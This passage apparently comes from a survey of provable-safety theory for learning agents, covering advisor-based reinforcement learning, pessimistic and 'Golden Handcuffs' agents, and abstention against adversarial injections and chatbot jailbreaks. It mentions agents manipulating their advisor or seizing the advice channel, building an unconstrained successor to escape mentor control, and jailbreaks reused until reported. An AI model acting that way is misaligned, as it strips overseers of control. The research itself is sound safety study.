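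Kosoy replied that the argument holds for a single policy judged over longer and longer periods. If its probability of falling into a trap is p, its regret after t rounds is at least of order pt. But the theorem concerns a family of policies, one for each planning horizon, and p shrinks as the horizon grows. For example, if p is 1/√t for a horizon of t rounds, the policy for a million rounds has a 0.1% risk and an expected loss of about 1,000, while the policy for 100 million rounds has a 0.01% risk and an expected loss of about 10,000. The expected loss per round falls to a tenth, even though the total rises.

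The reply answers Tom's objection but also limits what the theorem offers. Designers have to choose a horizon before they start the agent, and the bound doesn't cover an agent that runs far beyond it. The advisor must also become more careful as the horizon grows. In Kosoy's version of the toy world, the advisor's probability of taking the trap action must fall faster than e^(−t^(2/3)), which for a million rounds is e^(−10,000), up to constants.

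Tom also asked why the agent wouldn't delegate forever if there is always some chance of an infinitely bad outcome. Kosoy answered that total reward is bounded in this framework, so no outcome is infinitely bad. The most an agent can lose to a trap is all the reward it could have earned, and a small enough chance of that is worth taking. Delegating forever also loses reward, because the advisor in Kosoy's version earns only about half of what is possible.

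### What the advisor has to know

In the 2017 post, Kosoy concedes that its conditions amount to assuming an advisor who, in some sense, knows the true environment. Kosoy calls this unrealistic but thinks some such assumption is unavoidable, because no agent can solve problems like Heaven or Hell on its own. When the advisor has only beliefs about the world, the agent's performance approaches the best achievable with those beliefs, provided the agent is right to regard them as well calibrated. In practice, the advisor gives the agent its designers' knowledge without their having to write it down as a prior.

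In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy (2017) replaced the soft maximizer with a sane advisor. The soft maximizer had to favour the optimal action over all others, whereas a sane advisor may take it rarely but must avoid traps completely. This change raises the regret from order T^(2/3) to order T^(3/4). Michael Cohen commented under the post that the result seemed to apply only where the agent can get from any state to any other. But the proof excludes only states that the agent can't reach from its starting point, so it still covers traps that the agent could fall into.

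The same post allows for "corrupt" states, in which the advisor and the reward signal become unreliable. For instance, the agent might have manipulated the advisor or taken over the advice channel. The advisor must never take an action that could lead from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one, and the agent's check then rules out such actions too.

Kosoy points out that a sane advisor can already avoid every catastrophe, so the theorem doesn't help us study whether AI could prevent catastrophes that people can't. A later version of the framework relaxes this assumption by adding "dangerous" states, in which a catastrophe has a small probability δ of occurring at each step until someone averts it. The advisor has to be sane in safe states, but in dangerous ones it may lose some long-term value.

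In one example, someone can avert the catastrophe by entering the right n-digit binary code, but confirming a wrong code is fatal. The advisor doesn't know the code and types digits at random, but can usually tell whether a complete code is right. With 40 digits, there are about a trillion possible codes. If the catastrophe has a one in 100 million chance of happening at each step, it will almost certainly happen before the advisor finds the right code. Someone who knew the code would need about 40 steps and run a total risk of about one in 2.5 million.

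The agent has N hypotheses, each with its own code. It can type one of these codes and then delegate, and the advisor will almost never confirm a wrong code. As the codes get longer and δ shrinks at a suitable rate, the agent's chance of catastrophe goes to zero while the advisor's goes to one. The agent's advantage comes entirely from its prior, which narrows a trillion codes to a short list. If the list contained all trillion codes, the agent's search would be as hopeless as the advisor's.

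### A pessimistic agent

Few designers could write down a finite list that contains the real world. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite one, which may include every world that a computer could simulate. Their agent is pessimistic to a degree β, which might be 95%:

1. The agent ranks the possible worlds by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β.
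2. It works out how much reward each policy would earn in the worst of these worlds, and picks the policy that does best by this measure.
3. To decide whether to ask, it draws one possible world and one model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs. If the mentor would earn more in that world than the agent's own worst case, by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts if the agent's worst case is zero.

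Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability that the agent asks the mentor for help goes to zero. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 1/2. The agent learns to take the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is, so it does not merely imitate the mentor.

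Their main safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before. The agent never causes such an event unless the mentor has caused it first, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 1. The designers don't need to describe the event, or even to have thought of it.

The proof uses a "doomed" copy of the true world, which is identical until the event first happens and gives zero reward forever after. Until then, the two worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can make the copy less probable relative to the true world. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the worlds that the agent considers. Any policy that would immediately cause the event therefore has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either chooses another policy or asks the mentor.

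The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of the doomed copy. If that prior probability is one in a million, bounding the failure probability at 1% requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for an initial period. The agent's beliefs after this period serve as its prior, and may give the true world and its copy a much higher probability.

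The mentor only has to act safely, and does not have to recognize when an action the agent proposes is dangerous. Cohen and Hutter see this as an advantage over having a person watch the agent and intervene. We might trust a person never to carry out a complicated, disastrous plan, but that person might not notice an agent carrying one out.

The agent is only an idealization, because its calculations are intractable unless the list of worlds is very simple. The theorems also don't establish how quickly the agent reaches the mentor's level.

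### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen simplify this design and prove rates for it. Their Golden Handcuffs agent is a version of AIXI. Its prior gives each computable world a probability of 2^(−b), where b is the length in bits of its shortest program, so simpler worlds are more probable.

The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior includes worlds where the reward can fall to −L, for some large number L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and, as far as it knows, a lot to lose. Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent otherwise expects a reward of 1 at every step. A 1% chance of receiving −1,000 at every step from then on lowers its expected reward per step from 1 to about −9.

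Most of the time the agent simply maximizes expected reward under this prior. Two triggers hand control to a mentor:

- **The safety trigger.** If the highest expected value the agent can achieve is −1 or lower, a mentor takes the next step. With L = 1,000 and otherwise perfect rewards, this happens once the chance of permanent disaster reaches about 0.2%.
- **The random trigger.** At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor.

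The random trigger is how the agent learns what its mentors can achieve, and it fires less often over time. With γ = 0.9, it has a 1% chance of firing at step one million, and a mentor then takes control for 23 steps, so mentors are in charge almost a fifth of the time. By step one billion, they are in charge about 3% of the time.

Even if the agent runs forever, the expected number of times the safety trigger fires is at most (L/(1 − γ)) · ln(1/w), where w is the prior probability of the true world. As the agent keeps receiving rewards of at least 0, it becomes more confident that the next few rewards will be too. Raising L makes the agent safer, but it also raises this limit on calls to the mentors proportionally.

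### What its regret bound covers

Ebtekar and Cohen describe the agent's regret as order T^(2/3+ε), for any small positive ε. More precisely, they count the steps at which the agent's expected future reward is at least ε below its best mentor's, excluding mentors it hardly ever samples. The expected number of such steps grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). When T is a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 1% of the run.

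The exponent comes from balancing two quantities. If the random trigger fires with probability t^(−a), mentors spend roughly T^(1−a) steps exploring. Less exploration makes the agent's predictions about its mentors worse, and the resulting squared errors add up to about T^(2a). Both quantities are about T^(2/3) when a = 1/3. Because the theorem limits the sum of squared shortfalls, the shortfalls themselves could add up to about T^(5/6), ignoring logarithms. This growth is still sublinear, but it amounts to about 100,000 over a million steps.

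The comparison starts from wherever the agent is at each step, so it doesn't count past mistakes, and neither does γ-regret. Ebtekar and Cohen have a separate theorem about keeping the agent out of traps, and its guarantee depends on how novel the agent's situation is.

### Novelty as stopping complexity

Nearly every moment in a complicated environment is new in some trivial respect, so the agent needs a stricter definition of novelty. Ebtekar and Cohen use stopping complexity, which earlier researchers introduced in 2017 and 2018. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning, one piece at a time, and halts at exactly that moment.

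If a short program can recognize a reactor overheating, then "halt the first time the reactor overheats" is also a short program, so that moment has low stopping complexity. The 7,348,291st step of an uneventful run has higher stopping complexity, because a program that halts there has to contain that number or something equally specific. Oddly, step one million counts as fairly novel even if nothing unusual happens, because it is easy to specify, so a sufficiently cautious agent would call a mentor then too.

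The theorem uses a related quantity, the stopping probability: the chance that a program made of random bits would halt at exactly a given moment. Shorter programs contribute more to it. The stopping probabilities of all moments in a history add up to less than 1, so fewer than 1,000 moments can have a stopping probability of 0.1% or more. Therefore, only a limited number of moments can be very novel, however long the agent runs.

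### Why a mentor must go first

Let E be any event that a program can recognize from the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C)

then the reward-maximizing policy is never the first to trigger E. C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. The proof again uses doomed copies of worlds:

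1. A program that halts the first time E happens needs only slightly more than K(E) bits.
2. We can combine this program with any possible world to make a doomed copy. The copy behaves just like the original until the program halts, and then gives a reward of −L forever.
3. The extra program makes the copy less probable than the original by a factor of about 2^(−K(E)). Until E happens, the observations can't favour the original, because both predict the same things.
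4. Right after an action that triggers E, the probability of permanent disaster is therefore at least 2^(1−K(E)−C), where C absorbs the constants. This makes the agent's expected value at most 1 − (L + 1) · 2^(1−K(E)−C).
5. With L at or above the threshold, that value is below −1. But the reward-maximizing policy acts only when its best option is worth more than −1, and it always takes its best option. It therefore doesn't take the action that triggers E.

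For example, if K(E) + C is 20, the probability of disaster after E is at least one in 524,288. An L of about a million then makes the penalty large enough to bring the expected value just below −1. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L the agent needs.

A single value of L covers every event up to a certain complexity, including events nobody thought of. If a short program can recognize a catastrophe and the mentors would never cause it, the agent never causes it either. If a mentor causes an event for the first time, the safety trigger immediately hands control to a mentor, who could shut the agent down.

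The protection weakens as an event becomes familiar. If L is 1,000 times the threshold, the theorem rules out the reward-maximizing policy as the cause of the first 36 occurrences, but not of the 37th. Weaker protection is reasonable for harmless events, but it would be dangerous if the mentors sometimes made a small mistake that the agent could repeat on a much larger scale.

The theorem does not cover a disaster that leaves no trace in the agent's record, unless a short program can recognize the actions that cause it. The size of C is also unknown and depends on the programming language that defines the prior.

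### Limits of the Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent is not computable, because its prior covers every possible program. A version that guards only against events a program can recognize quickly would be computable, but still very slow. They hope that neural networks can approximate the agent, since some recent work attributes the success of deep learning to a similar preference for simple explanations. They say that only experiments can show whether some level of caution is both safe and useful on real tasks.

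The agent also avoids good events that have never happened before. If a short program can recognize the cure for a disease but no mentor can find that cure, the agent will not be the first to find it. More capable or more adventurous mentors would help, but someone would have to establish that they are safe. Even a normally safe mentor might be unsafe when it takes over in a situation that the agent or another mentor has created.

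Finally, the agent might build a successor that doesn't have to defer to the mentor. Even if the mentor then took control of the original agent, they might be unable to stop the successor. The theorem could cover the event of building a successor, but only if a short enough program can recognize it. A program that recognizes every way of setting up another AI system might be very long.

### When the true world is missing from the prior

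A Bayesian agent can be confidently wrong if its prior leaves out the true world. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can take an action without asking its advisor if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent considers. If all of these hypotheses are wrong about the same trap, the agent enters it without asking.

The Golden Handcuffs theorem about first-time events is an exception because its proof doesn't assume that the prior contains the true world, so it holds for any history. The regret bound and the limit on how often the safety trigger fires still require this assumption. The theorem also depends on a prior that includes every computable world, and any version we could run would have to leave most of them out.

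Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that no practical list of exact models can contain the real world. An exact description would need an astronomical number of states, and the physical world performs far more computation than any agent inside it. One common remedy adds a term to the regret bound for the distance between the true world and the nearest model, but this term grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the mismatch adds 0.01 to the loss each round, it adds 10,000 over a million rounds, and the average extra loss never shrinks. The remedy also usually requires a model that is nearly right everywhere, whereas real approximations tend to be good in some situations and useless in others.

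Appel and Kosoy instead use imprecise models, which describe only part of the world. For each action, an ordinary model gives one probability distribution over outcomes, while an imprecise model gives a set of them. In every round, an adaptive adversary may pick any distribution from the set. The model is true if the actual distribution always lies in the set. For example, a household robot's model could give precise probabilities for how a cup moves when the robot pushes it, but only wide ranges of probabilities for what the people in the kitchen will do.

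Regret also needs a different comparator, the maximin value of each imprecise model. This is the highest average reward that an agent could guarantee if it knew the model and the adversary did its worst. Regret is the difference between this value and the average reward the agent actually gets. Suppose the robot can always deliver a cup through the hallway with an 80% success rate, while the kitchen route succeeds between 50% and 95% of the time, depending on the people there. The maximin value is 80%. Now suppose people always make way, so the kitchen route's success rate never falls below 90%, and the robot's list also contains a model with this narrower range. Both models are then true, and the robot's average must approach at least 90%.

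Kosoy (2024) proved the first of these bounds in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, for problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions, each with its own unknown set of distributions. Appel and Kosoy developed a general theory of which classes of imprecise models an agent can learn with regret that grows as T raised to a power below 1. For a class of problems with a linear structure, they obtain regret of order √T, ignoring logarithms. This bound is proportional to the dimension of the model class, whereas the earlier one grew with its square. For reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, they bound regret over T episodes by order H√(S³AT), again ignoring logarithms. They do not have an efficient algorithm for this setting, and whether one exists with regret of order √T is an open question.

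This is a good answer to the claim that realizability is hopeless, because a model can be true without being complete. But some model on the list must still be both true and narrow enough to be useful, since a model that allows every outcome is always true but guarantees nothing.

The answer does not yet extend to traps. An imprecise model must hold in every round, whatever happened before. If one action could permanently reduce all rewards to zero, a true model would have to allow a reward of zero after every action, because the agent would receive zero whatever it did once in the trap. The maximin value would then be zero, and an agent that entered the trap in the first round would have no regret. Dividing time into episodes avoids this only if the environment resets between them. Neither work includes an advisor who could keep the agent out of the trap.

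## The case for abstaining when there is nobody to ask

All these agents rely on a mentor or advisor, who may not be available. A learner without one can still abstain, for example by refusing a request or stopping a robot arm. Since a learner could avoid every mistake by always abstaining, the theorems bound both its mistakes and its unnecessary abstentions.

### Learners that know what they know

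In *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), an adversary chooses the inputs, and the learner either answers each one or says "I don't know" and is then told the correct answer. A single wrong answer counts as failure, so the theorems limit how often the learner says "I don't know".

For a finite class, a simple algorithm meets this standard. It keeps the same list of surviving rules as halving, answers if they all agree, and otherwise abstains. After each abstention it sees the correct answer, which eliminates at least one rule, so with N rules it abstains at most N − 1 times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them when present. The owner doesn't know which patrons these are, but wants to predict from who is there whether a fight will break out. With 20 patrons there are more than a million possible groups, but only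 380 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner says "I don't know" at most 379 times.

Halving would make at most 8 mistakes in the same bar. The difference is much larger when each possible rule labels exactly one input as 1, because an ordinary learner then makes only one mistake. With a million possible inputs, a learner that may never be wrong has to abstain on every new input until the one labeled 1 appears, which can take 999,999 abstentions.

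Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that allowing a few mistakes greatly reduces the number of abstentions needed. If the learner may make one mistake, it follows the majority when fewer than √N rules disagree with it, and abstains otherwise. Each abstention eliminates at least √N rules, so there are at most √N abstentions before the mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than √N rules, so the learner can avoid a second mistake with fewer than √N further abstentions. For a million rules, the total is at most 2,000 abstentions, compared with 999,999 when no mistakes are allowed. With k mistakes the limit is (k + 1) · N^(1/(k+1)), which for a million rules and five mistakes is 60.

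These bounds are useless for infinite classes such as thresholds, where an adversary that keeps choosing midpoints can make the learner guess or abstain forever.

### Arbitrary test inputs in a batch

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) obtained guarantees for infinite classes by separating training from testing. The learner first trains an ordinary classifier on n labelled i.i.d. examples. An adversary who knows everything, including the classifier, then chooses n test inputs. The learner sees the whole batch without labels before it decides which inputs to reject.

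Seeing the batch is essential, because an adversary who finds one error can repeat it. A single copy may look like an ordinary input, but a thousand copies form a suspicious cluster. The algorithm, Rejectron, finds such clusters like this:

1. It looks for another rule in the class that agrees with the classifier on the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs.
2. It rejects every input on which the two disagree.
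3. It repeats these steps until it finds no more such rules.

If the classifier is wrong on many of the remaining test inputs, the correct rule itself meets the condition in step 1, so the algorithm can't stop yet. For a class of VC dimension d, the error rate on the test batch and the rejection rate on new inputs from the training distribution are both at most of order √(d/n), ignoring logarithms. With d = 10 and n = 100,000 examples, this is 1%, compared with 0.01% for ordinary i.i.d. learning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this square-root rate.

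The guarantee doesn't limit how many unfamiliar inputs the learner rejects. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 might have to reject every scan that shows COVID-19. In a small experiment, a variant of the algorithm trained on handwritten lower-case letters rejected mostly capitals and classified the rest accurately.

A hospital usually can't hold scans until it has a large batch. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that running the algorithm afterwards could still be useful, since a cluster of rejected scans might reveal a new disease.

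### Injected inputs in an ordinary stream

Most deployed systems have to respond to each input as it arrives. For this case, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, proposed what later papers call the adversarial injection model. The adversary first picks a "clean" distribution and a correct rule from the class. Each of the T rounds then goes like this:

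1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input of its choice. If it doesn't, the input is a random draw from the clean distribution.
2. The learner predicts a label or abstains.
3. The learner sees the correct label, whether or not the input is clean.

Every wrong prediction counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts as one only if the input was clean. The learner never finds out which inputs were clean, and the adversary may inject any number of its own inputs.

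With thresholds, the learner can avoid all mistakes by abstaining whenever an input falls in the gap where the threshold could still be. The adversary can keep sending midpoints, but abstaining on them carries no penalty, and their labels only narrow the gap. After n clean inputs, the next one falls in the gap with probability at most about 2/n. Over a million rounds, the learner therefore abstains on at most about 28 clean inputs on average, whereas a learner that must always predict can expect 500,000 mistakes.

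Such extreme caution fails for a slightly richer class, in which each rule labels the inputs between two limits as 1 and all others as 0. Even if a million inputs have all been 0, the next could lie in a tiny interval labelled 1, so a learner that never guesses would have to abstain on almost every new input. Goel and colleagues suggest a learner that checks the nearest earlier input on each side. If the two have the same label, it predicts that label, and otherwise it abstains. It can make at most one mistake, because the mistake reveals where the interval is. On average, it makes fewer than 100 clean abstentions in a million rounds.

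### When the learner knows the clean distribution

Goel and colleagues extended this idea to every class of finite VC dimension, for a learner that knows the clean distribution. Their algorithm makes at most d² · ln T mistakes and 6d clean abstentions in expectation. With d = 10 and a million rounds, these bounds are about 1,400 mistakes and 60 clean abstentions. They conjectured that mistakes could grow in proportion to d instead of d², and Blanchard and colleagues proved this in November 2026.

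The new algorithm keeps track of the rules that are still possible and computes a score that measures how many labellings of clean inputs they allow:

score = ρ₀ + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d · ρ_d

Here ρ_k is the probability that the remaining rules can label k random clean inputs in every possible way (ρ₀ is 1), and β is a positive number that the designer chooses. For each new input, the learner does the following:

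1. It computes what the score would be if the label were 0, and what it would be if the label were 1.
2. If both are more than three quarters of the current score, it abstains.
3. Otherwise, it predicts the label with the higher score.
4. If the prediction is wrong, it removes every rule that agrees with it.

Suppose the rules are thresholds and clean inputs are uniform on [0,1]. The score is then 1 plus β times the width of the gap. With β = 1,000,000, it starts at about a million. If the first input is 0.5, either label would cut the score roughly in half, so the learner guesses, because even a wrong guess would teach it a lot. An adversary that keeps choosing midpoints can make every guess wrong, but each mistake halves the gap. After about 20 mistakes, the gap is less than a millionth wide. Halving it again would cut the score by less than a quarter, because the score also includes the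 constant 1. A wrong guess would now teach the learner much less, so it starts to abstain. By then, fewer than one in a million clean inputs fall in the gap.

The limit on mistakes follows from the same halving-style argument for every class. A mistake leaves at most three quarters of the score. The score starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, because the correct rule always remains. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

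d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

The argument for limiting abstentions on clean inputs uses sets of k clean inputs that the remaining rules can label in every possible way. The current input splits these rules into those that label it 0 and those that label it 1. If both groups can label a set in every way, then the remaining rules can do the same for that set and the current input together. The two groups' scores therefore add up to at most the current score plus an extra amount for these larger sets. When the learner abstains, the two scores add up to more than one and a half times the current score, so the extra amount must be more than half the current score.

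This rarely happens with a clean input. When the input is clean, the larger set consists of k + 1 random clean inputs and has weight β^(k+1) in the score but only β^k in the extra amount. On average, the extra amount is therefore at most 1/β of the score, so it exceeds half the score with probability at most 2/β. Over T rounds, the expected number of abstentions on clean inputs is at most 2T/β.

With d = 10 and T = β = 1,000,000, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and can expect at most two clean abstentions. A smaller β lowers the limit on mistakes but raises the limit on expected clean abstentions. At β = 1,000, the limits are 240 and 2,000. The limit on mistakes holds in every run, even against an adaptive adversary that injects 999,999 of the million inputs. The learner also doesn't need to see the label after it abstains, which matters when there is nobody to supply it.

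Knowing the clean distribution is a strong assumption, because the learner needs precise values for probabilities that may be tiny. Edelman and Goel (2026) note in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the obvious way to estimate the probabilities used by the 2023 algorithm would take T^(O(d)) samples. For d = 10 and T = one million rounds, that is 10^60 samples if the exponent is exactly d. Computing the new score also typically takes time exponential in d.

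### When the clean distribution is unknown

Blanchard and colleagues explain why a learner that doesn't know the clean distribution can't reliably estimate its uncertainty from past inputs. Suppose it calculates the fraction of past inputs whose labels it couldn't have worked out from the others. An adversary can inject thousands of copies of an old input. Each copy's label follows from the other copies, so the fraction falls towards zero, although the learner has learned nothing new.

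*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension when the distribution is unknown and the adversary is oblivious. The method combines many learners, each based on a different guess about which past inputs were clean. At the best balance between mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs, both grow roughly like T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, that is about 32,000 of each, ignoring logarithms, constants and the dependence on the VC dimension.

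Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Edelman and Goel prove that the expected total of mistakes and clean abstentions must grow at least like √T, even for a class of VC dimension 1 and an oblivious adversary. For a million rounds, their construction looks roughly like this:

1. The inputs are the nodes of a tree, and every node above the bottom level has 1,000 children. Each rule labels the nodes on one path from the root to the bottom as 1 and all others as 0.
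2. The adversary chooses a path at random and divides the run into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. In the first block the inputs are random children of the root, in the second they are random children of the next node on the path, and so on.
3. The adversary picks one block at random and makes its distribution the clean one. The inputs in all other blocks are injections.

Only one of the 1,000 possible inputs in each block has the label 1, so a learner that predicts 0 for a new input has about a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. If it abstains, there is a one in a thousand chance that the block is the clean one and the abstention counts against it. Either way, its wrong predictions and counted abstentions total on the order of 1,000 over a million rounds. A learner that knew the clean distribution could abstain in the other 999 blocks without penalty.

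Edelman and Goel also give an algorithm for rules that separate points in a plane with a straight line. Over T rounds, its total of mistakes and abstentions on clean examples grows roughly as T^(2/3), which is about 10,000 for a million rounds. Other researchers showed in 2021 that an attacker who adds correctly labelled training examples can prevent a learner from robustly learning these rules if the learner must always predict. Such an attacker may need many examples to cause one mistake. In the injection model, the learner can abstain on those examples without penalty, so the attack achieves little.

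In November, Blanchard and colleagues largely settled the question for oblivious adversaries. Their learner uses a weighted count of the sets of past inputs that could take any combination of labels if it forgot their labels. Injected copies can't dilute this count as they would a fraction. The proof relies on the clean inputs arriving in random order. In any history, only a limited number of inputs would make the learner abstain if they came last, so as more clean inputs arrive, the latest is less likely to be one of them.

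The designer can choose any α with 0 ≤ α < 1. The number of mistakes is of order T^α, and the number of clean abstentions is of order d · T^(1−α). The best choice of α makes their total of order √(dT), and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor for every class of VC dimension d.

For d = 10 and a million rounds, √(dT) is about 3,200. With the constants included, the limit on mistakes at this balance is about 21,500, while the lower bound guarantees only about 3 errors in total. The contrast with a known distribution is clearer in how the bounds grow. If the run becomes a hundred times longer and β rises with it, the known-distribution limit rises only from 480 mistakes to 640, whereas √(dT) becomes ten times larger.

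The proof for an unknown clean distribution doesn't work against an adversary that adapts to the clean inputs, because changing their order also changes what the adversary injects. Blanchard and colleagues have a separate result for adaptive adversaries, but it requires classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers. For linear classifiers with p input features, the limit on mistakes includes a term of order p⁵ · (ln T)⁵. Ignoring constants, this term is about 16 million for two features and a million rounds, which is more than the number of rounds, so the bound is uninformative at that length. It is still an open question whether a learner can handle every class of finite VC dimension against an adaptive adversary without knowing the clean distribution.

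### When a single mistake can cost anything

In the injection model, every mistake counts the same. *Learning When Not to Learn*, by Liaw and Plaut, instead lets the harm from a single action be arbitrarily large. The agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations. In each round it sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows the policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower bound. It gets feedback only when it follows the policy.

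In the model, the point 0 is the most familiar situation, and an input's distance from 0 measures how unfamiliar it is. The policy's reward is positive at 0 and changes by at most L per unit of distance. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns than one that always knows whether to act.

The first theorem shows that a single action taken without looking at the input can make an agent's expected regret infinite. Suppose an input has distance 2 with probability 1/2, distance 4 with probability 1/4, distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward for acting is 1 minus the distance, an agent that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret, however well it behaves afterwards. So does an agent that abstains for the first ten rounds and then acts without looking at the input. Standard algorithms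 also act without looking at the input, because they begin by trying every action once.

The theorem applies only to distributions with an infinite average distance. If the average distance is finite, one careless action has a finite expected loss, though it may be very large.

The second theorem covers runs in which every input is far from anything familiar. Suppose a run has a million rounds, every input has a distance of one million, and L is 1. In one possible world, acting always gives a reward of 1. In another, it always gives −999,999. The agent can't tell the two apart without acting. If it acts even once, it loses 999,999 in the bad world. Never acting avoids that loss but misses a reward of one million in the good world. Whatever the agent's strategy, its expected regret is therefore about 500,000 or more in at least one of the worlds, just as in Heaven or Hell.

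Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm learns only from mistakes it can afford:

1. It draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the point 0 and always abstains outside it.
2. It divides the region into small boxes.
3. In each box, it follows the policy until the average reward shows with high confidence that the policy does harm there. From then on, it abstains in that box.

For a million rounds the radius is about 13.8. With L = 1, no action in the trusted region can have an expected reward much below −14, so the agent can accept the risk of testing the policy there. The agent needs to know in advance L, how noisy the rewards are and how long the run will be.

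The algorithm achieves sublinear regret, but only for i.i.d. inputs from a fixed distribution. With n input dimensions, regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T)

where σ² measures the noise. The first term covers learning inside the trusted region. The second covers opportunities the agent misses by abstaining outside it. In the example with doubling distances, the agent abstains on an eighth of the inputs in a run of a million rounds and a sixteenth in a run of a billion.

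The first term is also large. Even in one dimension, T^(2/3) · (ln T)² is about 1.9 million for a million rounds, so the bound is useless at that length unless the constants are small. For a billion rounds, the same expression is about 43% of T.

This work drops the usual limit on losses but brings back the i.i.d. assumption. The cap on the harm from one action follows from the distance limit, so it holds for any sequence of inputs, i.i.d. or not. The i.i.d. assumption makes the agent useful as well as cautious, because inputs from a fixed distribution fall outside the growing trusted region less and less often. If the inputs drift away from familiar ones, the agent may end up abstaining all the time.

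Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that the errors they study are irreparable only relative to the length of the run. A loss of one million is ruinous over a million rounds but hardly matters over a trillion. An agent in a trap, in contrast, keeps losing reward however long the run lasts.

### Using abstention against jailbreaks

The injection model fits jailbreaks fairly well. Ordinary requests form the clean stream, attackers inject as many prompts as they like, and a chatbot loses nothing by refusing the injected prompts. If the chatbot knew the distribution of ordinary requests, the limit of 480 mistakes would be the same for ten attacks as for 900,000. It wouldn't need to know which prompts were attacks. An attacker couldn't succeed with the same jailbreak twice, because the first success would eliminate every rule that allows it.

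This approach doesn't need a mentor to answer questions in advance, but it works only if someone tells the learner when it was wrong. A user who gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot has no reason to report it, and the same prompt will keep working until somebody does.

Even with perfect feedback, a limit of 480 mistakes may be far too high when a single answer could help someone build a biological weapon and the attacker chooses which requests to try. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which ensures that each mistake their agent makes adds little risk. The injection model doesn't make this assumption. Liaw and Plaut do limit the harm from each action, but their limit depends on harmful inputs being far from familiar ones. A jailbreak that closely resembles an innocent request would violate this condition unless the distance measure could separate the two.

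The labels must also fit some rule in the class. Goel and colleagues say that their techniques depend strongly on this, and *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) explains why some such assumption is necessary. When an adversary picks the test inputs, only the labels can connect them with the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule is wrong on a share η of both training and test data, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below order √η, which is about 10% when η is 1%. People often disagree about which requests a chatbot should refuse, so a perfect rule may not exist. In the algorithm for a known distribution, a single false label could permanently eliminate the best rule, as in halving.

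Finally, abstaining has to be safe. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which branch of a program will run and starts on it early. If it abstains, it waits for the answer. Similarly, a chatbot can safely refuse to help with a weapon. But an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database could leave the data unusable. Yu and Blanchard suggest that abstention could trigger a cautious default policy or human review, and Goel and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could hand control to the driver. Human review and a handover both require somebody to be available.

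When abstaining on injected inputs carries no penalty, the score can also hide harm to ordinary people. A patient with a disease missing from the clean distribution counts as an injected input, just as an attacker's input does, so a system could refuse to diagnose every such patient without any effect on its score. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that rejections can be harmful when they fall unevenly on different groups. Their example is software that classifies gender from photographs and is highly inaccurate for people with dark skin, probably because its training data contained mostly light-skinned faces. In such cases they recommend collecting more diverse data, even if that is more expensive, or not using machine learning at all.

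## The case that these theorems leave the safety problem unsolved

Each of these theorems has its own limits, but some objections apply to all of them. Several came up when Alex Zhu published *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which explains Christiano's plan for building safe AI. Zhu reports that Christiano had no major disagreements with the final version, and Christiano defended the plan in the comments. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, and Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, questioned what the plan's guarantees would establish. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that training could produce the systems the plan needs.

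### Matching an unsafe comparator

Low regret means the learner does nearly as well as its comparator, which is of little use if the comparator is unsafe. Suppose a chatbot receives a million dangerous requests and learns from 1,000 refusal rules, the best of which wrongly complies with 1% of them. The best rule would give 10,000 harmful answers, and the Hedge bound allows the chatbot 11,860. Only the additional 1,860 count as regret.

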